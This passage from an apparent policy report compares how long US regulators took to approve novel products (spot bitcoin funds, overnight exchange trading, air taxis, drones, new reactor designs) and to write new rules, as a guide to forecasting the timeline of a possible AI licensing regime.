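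The Exchange Act requires exchange rules to be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation. For a bitcoin fund, the SEC wanted the listing exchange to have an agreement to share surveillance data with a regulated bitcoin market "of significant size". Most bitcoin traded on lightly regulated platforms, and the SEC found that no applicant met the test. By March 2023 it had refused more than 20 proposals, according to Gary Gensler, its chair at the time.

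The SEC's position weakened when it accepted bitcoin futures funds. The first began trading in October 2021, and in April 2022 the SEC approved a rule change for another, reasoning that surveillance of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's bitcoin futures market was good enough. Two months later it refused to let Grayscale, an asset manager, convert its bitcoin trust into a listed spot fund. Grayscale sued, and on August 29, 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained why it treated such similar products differently. The court reasoned that futures and spot prices moved together almost perfectly, so manipulation of one should show up in the other.

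The court threw out the refusal but did not order the SEC to approve the fund, so the SEC could have looked for a better reason to refuse. It did not appeal, and on January 10, 2024 it approved 11 spot bitcoin proposals in a single order. Most of the funds began trading the next day.

| Where the count starts | Date | Time to approval on January 10, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt to register a fund (Winklevoss) | July 1, 2013 | 10 years 6 months |
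| First exchange proposal to list one | June 30, 2016 | 7 years 6 months |
| Exchange proposal for Grayscale's fund | October 19, 2021 | 2 years 3 months |
| Latest exchange proposal for the ARK 21Shares fund | April 25, 2023 | 8.5 months |
| Exchange proposal for BlackRock's fund | June 29, 2023 | 6.5 months |
| Court ruling | August 29, 2023 | 4.5 months |

BlackRock's 6.5 months is how long a well-timed applicant waited once the main obstacle had gone. For someone forecasting in 2013 when Americans could buy a spot bitcoin fund, the relevant figure was ten and a half years.

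The SEC had refused the first two proposals for the ARK 21Shares fund, and the 240-day limit for deciding on the third ended on January 10, 2024. The SEC approved all the pending proposals that day, so that deadline appears to have set the date for the whole group.

Later funds were approved much faster. The SEC approved rule changes for funds holding ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, in May 2024, and those funds began trading in July. On September 17, 2025, the SEC approved generic listing standards, which let an exchange list a qualifying commodity or cryptocurrency fund without a separate rule change for that fund. One way to qualify is for futures on the asset to have traded for at least six months on a regulated market that shares surveillance data with the exchange, which made the test that had blocked bitcoin funds for years a routine listing criterion.

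The standards removed a step that could take 240 days, though issuers still had to register their shares. A fund from the asset manager Bitwise that holds the cryptocurrency solana began trading on October 28, 2025, 41 days after the SEC approved the standards. The government was partly shut down at the time, and Bitwise used a provision under which a registration takes effect automatically after 20 days. Issuers normally agree to a delay, which stops that from happening.

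### Overnight trading in 2026

The most recent first-of-kind case in US exchange trading is overnight trading, which 24X first proposed in 2022. The SEC approved the exchange in November 2024, but did not yet allow it to open at night. According to *24X National Exchange LLC Request for Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief* by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, 24X had 18 months to file a further rule change for the overnight session. It also had to wait until the industry's shared data feeds, which combine prices from all exchanges, ran at those hours. 24X therefore opened in October 2025 with trading only from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m.

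In December 2025, 24X asked the SEC for permission to start overnight trading before the feeds were ready. The SEC called this request novel too, because no exchange operated while the feeds were off. As its May 27, 2026 deadline approached, 24X also filed for more time. The exchange operator Cboe (2026) had already proposed competing 23-hour trading on one of its exchanges in March 2026, also to begin only when the feeds were ready.

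24X, Cboe's exchange, Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and MEMX all began overnight trading on December 6, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026). They now trade from Sunday evening to Friday evening, with a one-hour pause each night from Monday to Thursday. 24X started four years and eight months after its first application, and Cboe about nine months after its proposal. 24X got no head start over its rivals, unlike the pioneering device makers in Stern's study.

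Investors could already trade at night on private venues, which operate under lighter rules than exchanges and were handling an average of 144.6 million shares a night in August 2026. Measuring only exchange approvals would miss this trading, just as counting only licenses would miss AI models that companies released before any licensing rule applied to them.

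## New kinds of aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no deadline for approving or rejecting a new aircraft, whereas the SEC must decide on a novel exchange proposal within 240 or 270 days unless the applicant agrees to wait. The closest equivalent is that an application for most small aircraft lapses after three years unless the FAA extends it.

### How the FAA approves a design

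The FAA's approval of an aircraft's design is called type certification. Its stages overlap in practice, but the order is roughly this:

1. The manufacturer applies.
2. The FAA and the manufacturer settle the certification basis, which is the list of standards the design must meet.
3. They agree on the means of compliance, meaning how the manufacturer will show that it meets each standard. For a rule about surviving an engine failure, this might be a test flight in which the pilot shuts an engine down.
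4. The manufacturer runs the tests. Near the end, the FAA issues a Type Inspection Authorization and its own pilots fly the aircraft.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate.

A company that wants to sell rides also needs approval to run an air service, which the FAA handles separately.

For a conventional airplane, the second stage mostly consists of looking up existing rules, because the FAA has them for small airplanes, large airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. If one feature is new, the agency adds "special conditions" for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, gives an example in *Electric Aircraft* (2026). The engine maker Safran had to show that the high-voltage wiring in its electric engine was protected against discharges that could start a fire, a risk the existing engine rules did not adequately cover.

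The FAA has no standing airworthiness rules for powered-lift aircraft, which take off like helicopters and cruise like airplanes. Joby Aviation, a California company, is developing one, an electric air taxi with six tilting propellers and room for a pilot and four passengers. The FAA certifies each such aircraft as a "special class". It picks the airplane, engine and propeller rules that suit the design, writes new ones for the rest, and publishes the draft for comment.

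The new rules take time because the old ones are based on assumptions about how aircraft fail. Airplane rules are based on the airplane gliding if it loses power, and helicopter rules on the rotor continuing to turn and slow the descent. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Joby's aircraft replace both with a requirement for a "controlled emergency landing". Older rules also treat engine failure as a complete loss of thrust. On Joby's aircraft, a fault could instead produce too much thrust or leave a propeller pointing the wrong way, so the FAA had to define a "critical change of thrust" that covers those cases. The FAA received comments from 46 parties, including rival manufacturers and foreign regulators.

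### Joby and Archer

Joby applied in November 2018. Its main US rival, Archer Aviation, has an application dated March 2022 for Midnight, which also carries a pilot and four passengers.

The FAA had defined the powered-lift category more than two decades earlier without writing airworthiness standards for it. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the agency then made limited progress for over four years in deciding how to certify the new aircraft. According to Revolution.Aero's *DoT audit reports friction within FAA over eVTOL certification pathways*, some staff wanted to treat winged air taxis as small airplanes with special conditions, while others wanted the special-class route. Smart Cities Dive reported that the FAA disputed the inspector general's account of these discussions.

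In April 2022, the FAA chose the special class. The decision surprised the companies, which had expected the FAA to treat them as airplane makers. Joby had announced early in 2021 that it and the FAA had agreed on a certification basis, and Archer made a similar announcement later that year. The Air Current explained that each model now needed a new set of criteria.

| | Joby | Archer |
|---|---|---|
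| Application | November 2, 2018 | March 30, 2022 |
| Draft criteria | November 8, 2022 | December 20, 2022 |
| Final criteria published | March 8, 2024 | May 24, 2024 |
| Application to final criteria | 5 years 4 months | 2 years 2 months |
| Draft to final criteria | 16 months | 17 months |
| Type certificate | None as of November 2026 | None as of November 2026 |

Archer appears to have gained a lot of time by going second, but all of that gain came before the FAA published its draft criteria. The FAA then took about as long to finish Archer's criteria as Joby's, even though it gave many of the same answers to comments on both. Archer's process also looks shorter than it was, because the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Midnight uses March 2022 as the start date, although the company was already negotiating its certification basis in 2021.

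Joby's start date is also easy to get wrong. Its application ran past the three-year limit, so the FAA extended it and updated the applicable rules to those of June 14, 2022. The FAA's notice refers to that date at one point as the "application date". A forecaster who used it as the start would underestimate the length of the process by three and a half years.

The FAA also had to decide who could fly the new aircraft, and how. FAA's *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2024) sets the pilot training and operating rules, partly through a special regulation that lasts ten years. FAA (2024) described powered-lift as the first new category of civil aircraft since helicopters arrived in the 1940s. According to GAO, the rule was published in the Federal Register on November 21, 2024, and took effect on January 21, 2025. Pilots and operators had rules to follow before any of the new aircraft had been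 certified.

By November 2026, Joby had completed several certification tests and flown demonstrations in Texas and Florida under a federal pilot program, but FAA pilots had not started the flight tests that come near the end of certification. Before those can begin, Joby expects to spend the first half of 2027 training FAA pilots and doing more of its own flight tests (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). Joby has not announced a date for its type certificate.

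Archer was further behind. It had just received a limited certificate that allowed piloted demonstration flights from runways in Los Angeles. No pilot had yet taken its Midnight aircraft from vertical flight to flight on its wings. Archer hoped to do this before the end of 2026, and had to do it before it could seek similar permission for vertical operations.

### The dates the companies announced

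When Joby and Archer went public in 2021, both told investors that they would start commercial service in 2024. Later targets were set less far in advance but were no more reliable. GAO noted that the FAA itself said it was working to support the industry's goal of first piloted commercial flights in 2025.

| Announced | Company | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Joby and Archer | Commercial service in 2024 | FAA finished the certification criteria in 2024 |
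| May 2024 | Archer | Certification in 2025 | No certificate as of November 2026 |
| November 2025 | Joby | Final-stage flight testing to begin in 2026 | Moved to 2027 |
| August 2026 | Joby | First passengers under the pilot program by the end of 2026 | Moved to 2027 |
| November 2026 | Joby and Archer | First US passengers in 2027 | Pending |

The 2024 and 2025 entries come from AIN's *FAA Finalizes Airworthiness Criteria for Midnight eVTOL Aircraft* (2024) and Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025). The August 2026 target comes from Ryan's *Joby Sets September Start for Texas eIPP Flights* (2026).

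Joby's target launch date slipped by three years over a little under six years, so each year of waiting brought the launch only about six months closer. The target also became easier, because the original plan was a commercial service with a certified aircraft, while the 2027 flights would take place under the pilot program, possibly before certification.

The companies had reason to sound optimistic because they were raising money. FAA officials told GAO that some new manufacturers applied too early because they wanted certification documents to show investors. Early applications also make approval times harder to measure, because part of the wait is time the company spends finishing its design.

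But the signs of delay were public. Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* reported in 2026 that Joby still had work to do before it could start the flight tests that count toward certification. Someone who looked at the next stage instead of the launch date would have doubted that passengers would fly that year.

### Two extremes, the AW609 and the EH216-S

The AW609 is a civil tiltrotor, an aircraft whose large rotors swing forward after takeoff to act as propellers. Bell and Boeing started the program in 1996. Boeing soon left, an Italian partner joined, and the aircraft first flew in 2003. Bell sold its share in 2011, and the Italian group Leonardo now owns the program. A prototype broke up in flight in 2015, killing both test pilots. The FAA had still not certified the AW609 in 2025, more than 28 years after the program began.

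The Chinese company EHang got its EH216-S certified in less than three years. The EH216-S is an electric aircraft with 16 small propellers that carries two passengers and no pilot. China's aviation regulator accepted the application in January 2021, issued special conditions for the model in February 2022 and granted the type certificate in October 2023. The first two operators received permission to run commercial flights in March 2025, a little over four years after the application.

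One explanation for the gap is that the two regulators approved very different things. EHang's early business is short sightseeing flights on fixed routes at low altitude. The AW609 is supposed to carry up to nine passengers for hundreds of miles, in bad weather and at airplane altitudes. A manufacturer seeking approval for a wider range of uses must show that its aircraft is safe in more conditions.

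Design also affects how long approval takes. The EH216-S stays up on fixed propellers throughout flight, while the AW609 and Joby's aircraft must switch between lift from rotors and lift from wings, which adds ways to fail. But the EH216-S flies itself, which ought to have made approval harder.

The remaining explanation is the regulator. China has made low-altitude aviation an economic priority, and its agency wrote EHang's special conditions about 13 months after accepting the application. The FAA took more than five years to do the same for Joby. Slow rule-writing explains only part of the delay, though. Once the conditions were written, EHang needed 20 more months to get its certificate, and Joby still didn't have one after 32 months, as of November 2026.

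Europe's experience also suggests that written standards are not enough to ensure timely certification. The European regulator published common conditions for small vertical-takeoff aircraft in 2019, years before the FAA finished Joby's criteria. The German company Volocopter still was not certified in time to carry passengers at the 2024 Paris Olympics.

These cases differ in scope, design and regulator, so it is impossible to tell from them how much each explanation contributes. A better test would compare how long two regulators took to approve the same design for the same uses. Until such a case exists, EHang's time is a reasonable guide to how long a narrow approval takes when the regulator is under political pressure to act, but a poor one for a broad approval elsewhere.

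GAO's interviews with seven manufacturers show several sources of delay at the FAA. Four said the agency had too few experts in electric propulsion, and four said its process was not standardized or predictable enough. Three said they had to wait for FAA staff because the agency would not delegate routine checks to qualified outsiders. The FAA replied that it could not safely delegate until it had more experience. It also said in March 2026 that staff shortages were not delaying these projects, though eight months earlier two of its branches had been short eight experienced people.

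### Small drones

Drone rules show how an agency can approve a narrow use early and a broad one much later. Congress first told the FAA in 2012 to integrate drones into the national airspace, according to the agency's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The statute set a deadline of September 30, 2015.

The FAA proposed a rule for small drones in February 2015 and finished it in June 2016. The rule took effect that August, four and a half years after the statute and 11 months after the deadline. It allowed commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, generally in daylight, away from bystanders and within sight of the operator. Companies that wanted to fly farther, for example to inspect a long pipeline or deliver packages, usually needed a waiver.

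In 2024, Congress set new deadlines for Part 108, a rule on routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA had four months to publish a proposal and then 16 months from publication to finish the rule. It published the proposal on August 7, 2025, almost 11 months late. Because the second deadline counted from publication, it moved from January 2026 to December 7, 2026, so the FAA could meet it and still finish later than Congress had planned.

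The draft rule would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA reopened comments on this requirement in January 2026 and sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory reviewer, OIRA, on July 10. It was still under review on December 3, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). By then the review had lasted 146 days, 26 more than OIRA's usual maximum.

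Someone predicting in 2012 how long the United States would take to have drone rules could thus have been right with either four and a half years or nearly fifteen.

### Counting aircraft without certificates

The FAA received 23 certification projects involving electric propulsion between 2018 and March 2026, according to GAO. Fourteen were for vertical-takeoff aircraft, and the agency had issued criteria for only two of them, Joby's and Archer's. It had certified no crewed electric aircraft. Applicants had paused two of the 23 projects, and one ended in 2025.

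A forecaster should record when each program started, when someone last checked its status, and whether it was approved, pending or abandoned at that time. In November 2026, Joby's entry would be "at least eight years, pending" and Archer's "at least four years and seven months, pending". Statistical methods for unfinished cases can use these minimums.

Paused programs should keep their original start date, since the customer is still waiting, and so should programs that change owners. If the AW609's count restarted whenever a partner left, the longest case in the group would become several shorter ones.

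Abandoned programs need different treatment from pending ones, because they will probably never be approved. Suppose ten companies apply, six win approval within ten years and four give up. An applicant's chance of approval within ten years is 60 percent, but looking only at approvals would make it seem that every applicant succeeds. Leaving out failures would be a serious mistake for air taxis, because Lilium and Volocopter, two German developers that commented on Joby's draft criteria, both filed for insolvency in late 2024.

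### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the FAA, an AI licensing office would at first have to write criteria for products that fit no existing category, with few reviewers who had assessed anything similar. The dispute over air taxis also shows that an agency can lose years deciding which legal route to use before it considers any test results. A statute that named the route would remove that risk.

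Like drug approval, however, aircraft certification depends on a stable product. A manufacturer that changes a certified aircraft may need further approval, and the FAA wrote Joby's criteria so that they could also cover later models, as long as they still suit the changed aircraft. AI developers modify their models often and replace them within months. An eight-year review would outlast many generations of AI models, so a workable AI license would probably have to cover the developer's methods or a whole family of models.

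Delay also hurts different people in the two cases. Joby cannot run a routine commercial service until the FAA finishes, so it has a strong reason to push for a decision. AI companies already sell their models. If a licensing law let them continue until the agency had written its rules, slow rule-writing would do them little harm, and the agency would not face the kind of pressure that air taxi makers put on the FAA.

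## New nuclear reactor designs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has often taken most of a decade to approve a new reactor design. But in 2026 it allowed three developers to start building new kinds of reactor after reviews that it says took 14 to 18 months. The two figures measure different things, because the first is for approving a design and the second is for allowing construction. The NRC gives several kinds of approval, and most of them do not allow anyone to run a reactor.

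### Which approvals let a plant run

Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, the older route, a company gets a construction permit, builds the plant, and then needs an operating license before it can load fuel. Part 52, which the NRC added in 1989, lets a company apply for both permissions at once through a combined license. It also lets a designer seek approval for a standard design before anyone has chosen a site. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), both sets of rules mainly suit large light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant.

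| Approval | What the NRC decides | Can the plant run? |
|---|---|---|
| Design certification | The commissioners approve a standard design by writing a rule, so later applicants need not prove its safety again | No |
| Standard design approval | NRC staff find that a design meets the requirements, without a rule | No |
| Construction permit | A company may build at a particular site | No |
| Operating license | A company may run the finished plant | Yes |
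| Combined license | A company may build and run a plant at a particular site | Yes, once the NRC finds that the finished plant meets the license's acceptance criteria |

An approved design helps a later applicant but does not guarantee a license (Nuclear News, *NRC approves NuScale uprated SMR design*, 2025). A construction permit settles even less about the design. When NRC commissioners approved construction of reactor developer TerraPower's Wyoming plant in March 2026, they stressed that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design" (POWER Magazine, *A Historic First*). TerraPower expects to finish building in February 2031, and must then describe the plant as built and persuade the NRC that it is safe to operate.

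The AP1000, a large light-water reactor from Westinghouse, took 21 years to go from its certification application to commercial operation in the United States. Westinghouse applied in March 2002, the NRC issued a combined license for the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012, and the country's first AP1000 began commercial operation there in July 2023. Construction accounts for more than half of that time.

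### Reviews of complete designs

Westinghouse derived the AP1000 from its smaller AP600, which also relies on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling. NuScale, an Oregon company, likewise won approval for a small reactor and then sought approval for a more powerful version. The two pairs allow a comparison of first and follow-on designs.

| Design | Application | Staff approval | Final rule | Application to staff approval | Application to rule |
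|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP600 | June 26, 1992 | Sept 3, 1998 | Dec 23, 1999 | 6 years 2 months | 7 years 6 months |
| AP1000 | Mar 28, 2002 | Sept 13, 2004 | Jan 27, 2006 | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 10 months |
| AP1000 amendment | May 26, 2007 | Aug 5, 2011 | Dec 30, 2011 | 4 years 2 months | 4 years 7 months |
| NuScale, 50-megawatt modules | Dec 31, 2016 | Aug 28, 2020 | January 2023 | 3 years 8 months | 6 years |
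| NuScale, 77-megawatt modules | Dec 31, 2022 | May 28, 2025 | None needed | 2 years 5 months | Not applicable |

Most of these dates come from NRC records, including Travers's *Proposed Rule* (1999) for the AP600 and the NRC's *AP1000 Design Certification* (2006). The "staff approval" date is the day the staff finished their safety evaluation or issued the design approval that follows it.

Staff approval took 60 percent less time for the AP1000 than for the AP600, and a third less for NuScale's larger design than for its original one. In Stern's study, the first follow-on device took roughly 30 percent less time to approve than the pioneer. But Stern's follow-on devices could come from rival firms, while these reactor designers were submitting modified versions of their own designs, so they, as well as the regulator, had learned from the earlier review.

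NuScale's original design took six years from application to final rule, while its later, larger design took 2 years 5 months to approve. Comparing these figures exaggerates the improvement, because the later application was for a standard design approval, which involves no rule, and 29 months of the original six years came after the staff had finished their review. The starting point also affects the comparison. The NRC usually counts from the date it accepts an application for review, which it did within three months for the original application but only after seven months for the later one. Counted that way, the reviews took 41 and 22 months, which makes the later one look almost twice as fast.

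NuScale took about 15 years, from its first talks with the NRC in 2008, to get its 50-megawatt design certified. By then it was already replacing that design with a larger one, and had completed the application for the larger design three weeks before the certification rule.

### The AP1000's second round

The AP1000's 2006 certification left a good deal to settle before anyone could build the plant. For some systems, including piping and instruments, the NRC had approved a design process and criteria for judging the result rather than a finished design. In 2007, Westinghouse applied to amend the certification to fill in such gaps, make improvements and show that the plant could survive the impact of a large aircraft. The amendment took nine months longer than the original certification. From first application to amended rule, the AP1000 took 9 years 9 months, longer than the AP600.

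According to the NRC's *AP1000 Design Certification Amendment* (2011), Westinghouse sent five supplementary letters before the NRC accepted its application in January 2008. The company then submitted three more revisions of its design document, the last in June 2011, less than two months before the NRC staff finished their review.

The NRC finished its safety evaluation 17 months after its planned date of March 2010. In October 2009, NRC staff told Westinghouse that the company had not shown that parts of the shield building, which protects the reactor's containment from severe weather, could withstand the required loads. Westinghouse had to change the design and test it.

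Public opposition caused less delay. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the NRC received more than 13,500 submissions on the draft rule. Most were variations on two letters, and the great majority of commenters wanted a delay. The NRC published the final rule less than eight months after comments closed. Because it had proposed the rule before the staff finished their evaluation, the final rule came only five months after the evaluation, compared with 16 months for the original AP1000.

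### The regulator's time and the applicant's

NuScale's original application is the best-documented case of a long review for which the regulator and the applicant were both responsible. The NRC met its 42-month schedule, but its *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes many problems on both sides.

NuScale filed its application before it had finished the required piping design or the tests of a new valve in the emergency cooling system. Testing the valve during the review led to numerous design changes, which NRC staff then had to examine. The NRC tracked 29 especially difficult issues, some of which arose because the design or its supporting data were incomplete. The agency proposed that NuScale answer questions within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60 and met that limit about 70 percent of the time. Many of the late answers concerned the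 hardest issues, so they delayed important parts of the evaluation.

The NRC divided the review among many branches, and reviewers did not always know how much their piece mattered to the safety of the whole plant. Some spent more effort on minor matters than the risk justified. The staff gave NuScale no estimate of the hours they would need. Their tracking system did not link hours spent to progress, so they did not notice early that they were exceeding their internal estimates.

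NuScale complained that it had no clear way to challenge NRC staff's preliminary conclusions. One of its executives blamed most of its difficulties on the NRC's limited experience with such a new technology, according to Reuters Events' *NuScale outlines ‘challenges’ faced in meeting NRC regulations on SMR design*. The NRC declined to create a separate appeals process, replying that applicants could already take disputes to senior managers and that formal appeals would take up time on both sides.

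The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, puts more of the blame on the regulator. Its *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) shows that review costs rose from $24 million for a design that the NRC certified in 1997 to $95 million for one still under review in 2015, both in 2017 dollars. The NRC bills applicants for its staff's time, so costs are a rough measure of hours. The institute argues that staff had begun asking for more detail than they needed to judge safety. However, reviews took seven to ten years at both ends of the period, so their length did not grow in proportion to their cost.

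The institute's figures also include unfinished cases. Of the seven standard designs companies submitted between 1987 and 2007, five won certification, after a median of 8.2 years (counting only the AP1000's first certification). One applicant suspended its review after 7.2 years, and another was still waiting after 7.3 years. If neither design ever wins certification, the median for all seven is 9.1 years.

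No one can say how much of NuScale's 41 months was due to the company and how much to the NRC, because the company redesigned parts of the reactor while NRC staff reviewed others, and the NRC did not record its hours in a way that would separate the two. The costs are easier to separate. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million on the design and application, while the institute estimated in its report that NRC fees for the review and the rule would be $55 million to $65 million.

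### Construction permits from Kairos to Long Mott

Developers of reactors not cooled by ordinary water have mostly chosen the two-step route, which lets them start building before they finish the design. Kairos Power was an early example. Its Hermes project in Tennessee is a small test reactor cooled by molten salt, and Hermes 2 is a pair of similar reactors at the same site.

| Project | Application | Construction permit | Time |
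|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | September 2021 | December 2023 | About 27 months |
| Hermes 2 | July 2023 | November 2024 | About 16 months |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | March 28, 2024 | March 9, 2026 | 23 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | March 2025 | November 9, 2026 | About 19 months |

Hermes 2 took about 40 percent less time than Hermes, and its safety review reportedly needed 60 percent fewer staff resources. The NRC could reuse much of what it had learned about the same technology from the same company.

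The NRC accepted TerraPower's application for a sodium-cooled reactor almost eight weeks after filing, finished its safety evaluation in December 2025 and issued the construction permit three months later, according to its *TerraPower, LLC -- Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Application*. The company waited 23 months from filing to permit, after what its chief executive called years of discussions with the agency. The 18 months reported in Cowboy State Daily's *TerraPower Gets OK To Build Wyoming Nuclear Plant* (2026) covers only the technical review.

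The Long Mott plant will have four gas-cooled reactors from X-energy and will mainly supply steam to a Dow chemical site. The NRC had not issued a construction permit for a reactor of this type in almost 60 years. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) reproduces the agency's announcement, in which its chairman said it had met an 18-month schedule. The 18 months evidently began when the NRC accepted the application, not when it was filed.

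The NRC's second permit of 2026, issued before Long Mott's, went to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, for a small light-water reactor at Clinch River. According to NRC (2026), the review took 14 months, three months less than the agency had planned.

### Part 53

TerraPower needed four exemptions from NRC regulations, partly because the agency had written those regulations for light-water reactors. Congress had anticipated this problem in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019 and required the NRC to write a licensing framework for any reactor technology by the end of 2027.

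The result is Part 53, which sets safety goals that any type of reactor can meet. Developers show that their design meets these goals by using risk analysis, which estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. The NRC published its proposal on October 31, 2024 and the final rule on March 30, 2026, which took effect on April 29. NRC (2026) described it as the first new set of initial licensing regulations since 1989.

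The NRC finished the rule 21 months before its statutory deadline, which is rare. But Congress had allowed almost nine years, and the NRC took more than seven. It took nearly six years to publish a proposal, then only 17 months to issue the final rule. A forecaster who counted from the proposal would miss about four-fifths of the total time.

Part 53 is optional, so developers can still use Parts 50 and 52. All three developers that won permits in 2026 had applied before Part 53 existed, so their approval times don't show whether it is faster. The rules are still changing. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October it issued a final rule that lets its reviewers build on earlier authorizations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

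TerraPower could apply two years before Part 53 because older rules were available, with exemptions where they did not fit. The first applicants for an AI license would have no older rules to use.

### The 18-month limit

Congress pushed for faster licensing again in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement. The law also created a faster procedure, with a 25-month target, for certain combined licenses that reuse an approved design at an existing nuclear site.

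On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to adopt fixed deadlines for its decisions, including 18 months for applications to build and operate a new reactor and 12 months for applications to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC may pause the clock only when the applicant is at fault. To help meet these deadlines, the NRC proposed in March 2026 to shorten the hearings in which opponents contest a license. It also adopted a shorter format for the hearing it must hold on every construction permit, and first used it for Clinch River in August.

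The NRC now aims to decide on construction permits within 18 months. Developers using the two-step route also need an operating license, so meeting this target would not get a plant running within 18 months of the application. The NRC's older generic schedule allowed up to 36 months for the operating license alone.

### Why reviews have become faster

Supporters of the NRC's reforms credit better methods for the faster reviews. After the NuScale review, the agency's staff recommended using smaller teams drawn from several specialties and more audits, in which reviewers examine a company's calculations before sending written questions. The TerraPower reviewers did both. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, told POWER Magazine that the gains had come without major changes to the regulations. Stein took this as proof that the new mission statement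 had worked.

The timing partly supports this reading. In 2024, before the executive order, the NRC finished its safety review of Hermes 2 almost four months ahead of schedule. It approved NuScale's larger design two months ahead of schedule, only six days after the order, which was too soon for the order to have had much effect.

Political pressure probably explains more of the speed since then. NRC staff first planned to finish TerraPower's safety evaluation in August 2026. Their February 2025 draft was about a month early, but the final version was about eight months early, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*. Most of the time saved came after the change of president. The pressure may not have been the cause, since the original 27-month schedule may have been too cautious. These dates also don't show whether a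 hurried agency decides less carefully.

Some of the recent cases were also easier. NuScale's larger design built on one that the NRC had already certified. Clinch River had held a site permit since 2019, its developer had spent three years talking with the agency before applying, and its reactor uses a familiar coolant. For Long Mott, the NRC wrote an environmental assessment, which is shorter than the impact statement it prepared for TerraPower. But Long Mott's technology was new to the NRC, which had never approved a core made of fuel pebbles or a design that refuels while running.

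The biggest difference between the reviews is how much of the design the NRC had to evaluate. For the AP600 and NuScale's designs, it evaluated a nearly complete reactor, while a construction permit can leave many details for later. The AP1000's quick first certification postponed work that took more than four years to finish. If TerraPower or X-energy has to make major changes before it can get an operating license, the faster reviews of 2025 and 2026 will also have postponed some of the work.

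## How long agencies take to write new rules

The NRC's Part 53 took more than seven years to write, and the FAA's first small-drone rule took over four. But US agencies issue hundreds of rules a year, and these are only two slow cases. Legal scholars have argued since the early 1990s about whether federal rulemaking has become too slow. Those who think so call it "ossified" and say courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements that agencies can hardly issue rules. Others have timed thousands of rules and found that most take a year or two.

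### The ossification dispute

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee studied the 2,718 final rules that the Interior Department put through public comment between 1950 and 1990. The department's work includes national parks, federal land, endangered species and Indian affairs. They measured the time from proposal to final rule, and split the rules at the end of 1975 because critics date ossification to the mid-1970s.

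The department did slow down after 1975. Until then, it finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them. Afterward, it finished only about 40 percent in that time, but 65 percent within a year and 90 percent within roughly two. Only 17 rules in the whole set took five years or more, and none took ten. The department also issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period, and finished almost the same share of its proposed rules (88 percent, against 89 percent before).

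Some of the extra time went into explaining the rules. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun answering public comments in detail. In one 1959 rule, the agency addressed comments by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented".

Yackee and Yackee left out proposals that the department withdrew, because agencies often don't record when they give up on a rule. The times they report therefore cover only the seven in eight proposals that became rules.

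Pierce (2012), an administrative law scholar, replied in the same law review with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He accepted the numbers but argued that they came from the wrong rules. Most rules are uncontroversial, and nobody doubts that agencies can issue those quickly. The slow ones are the hundred or so a year that the White House classes as economically significant, generally because they affect the economy by at least $100 million a year.

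Pierce also objected to measuring from the proposal. Courts throw out a final rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it, so an agency has to do most of its work before it publishes the proposal. He cited a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. The EPA spent an average of four years on each rule before proposing it and one and a half years afterwards. It then kept revising many of them for years in response to petitions and lawsuits.

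From this ratio, Pierce estimated that most of the Interior Department's rules really took six to eight years. That estimate is too high because it multiplies two years, the time within which the department finished 90 percent of its rules, even though most took less than one year. It also assumes that routine land and wildlife rules need as much preparation as pollution standards, which contradicts Pierce's own point that routine rules are easy. Pierce was right, however, that nobody had measured the total time for a large sample of economically significant rules.

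### Which rules count, and from when

Two later studies partly filled that gap. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, studied 361 major rules issued between 2005 and 2014. Public Citizen, a consumer group that generally wants more regulation, studied over 20 years of economically significant rules. Both measured from when a rule first appeared in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules in progress. This captures some of the work done before a rule is proposed, though an agency may start earlier.

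Cato found a median of 401 days, about 13 months, and concluded that the system was working well enough. Public Citizen found an average of 2.4 years, rising to 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 years in the first half of 2016. According to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), a president might soon be unable to finish an economically significant rule in one term.

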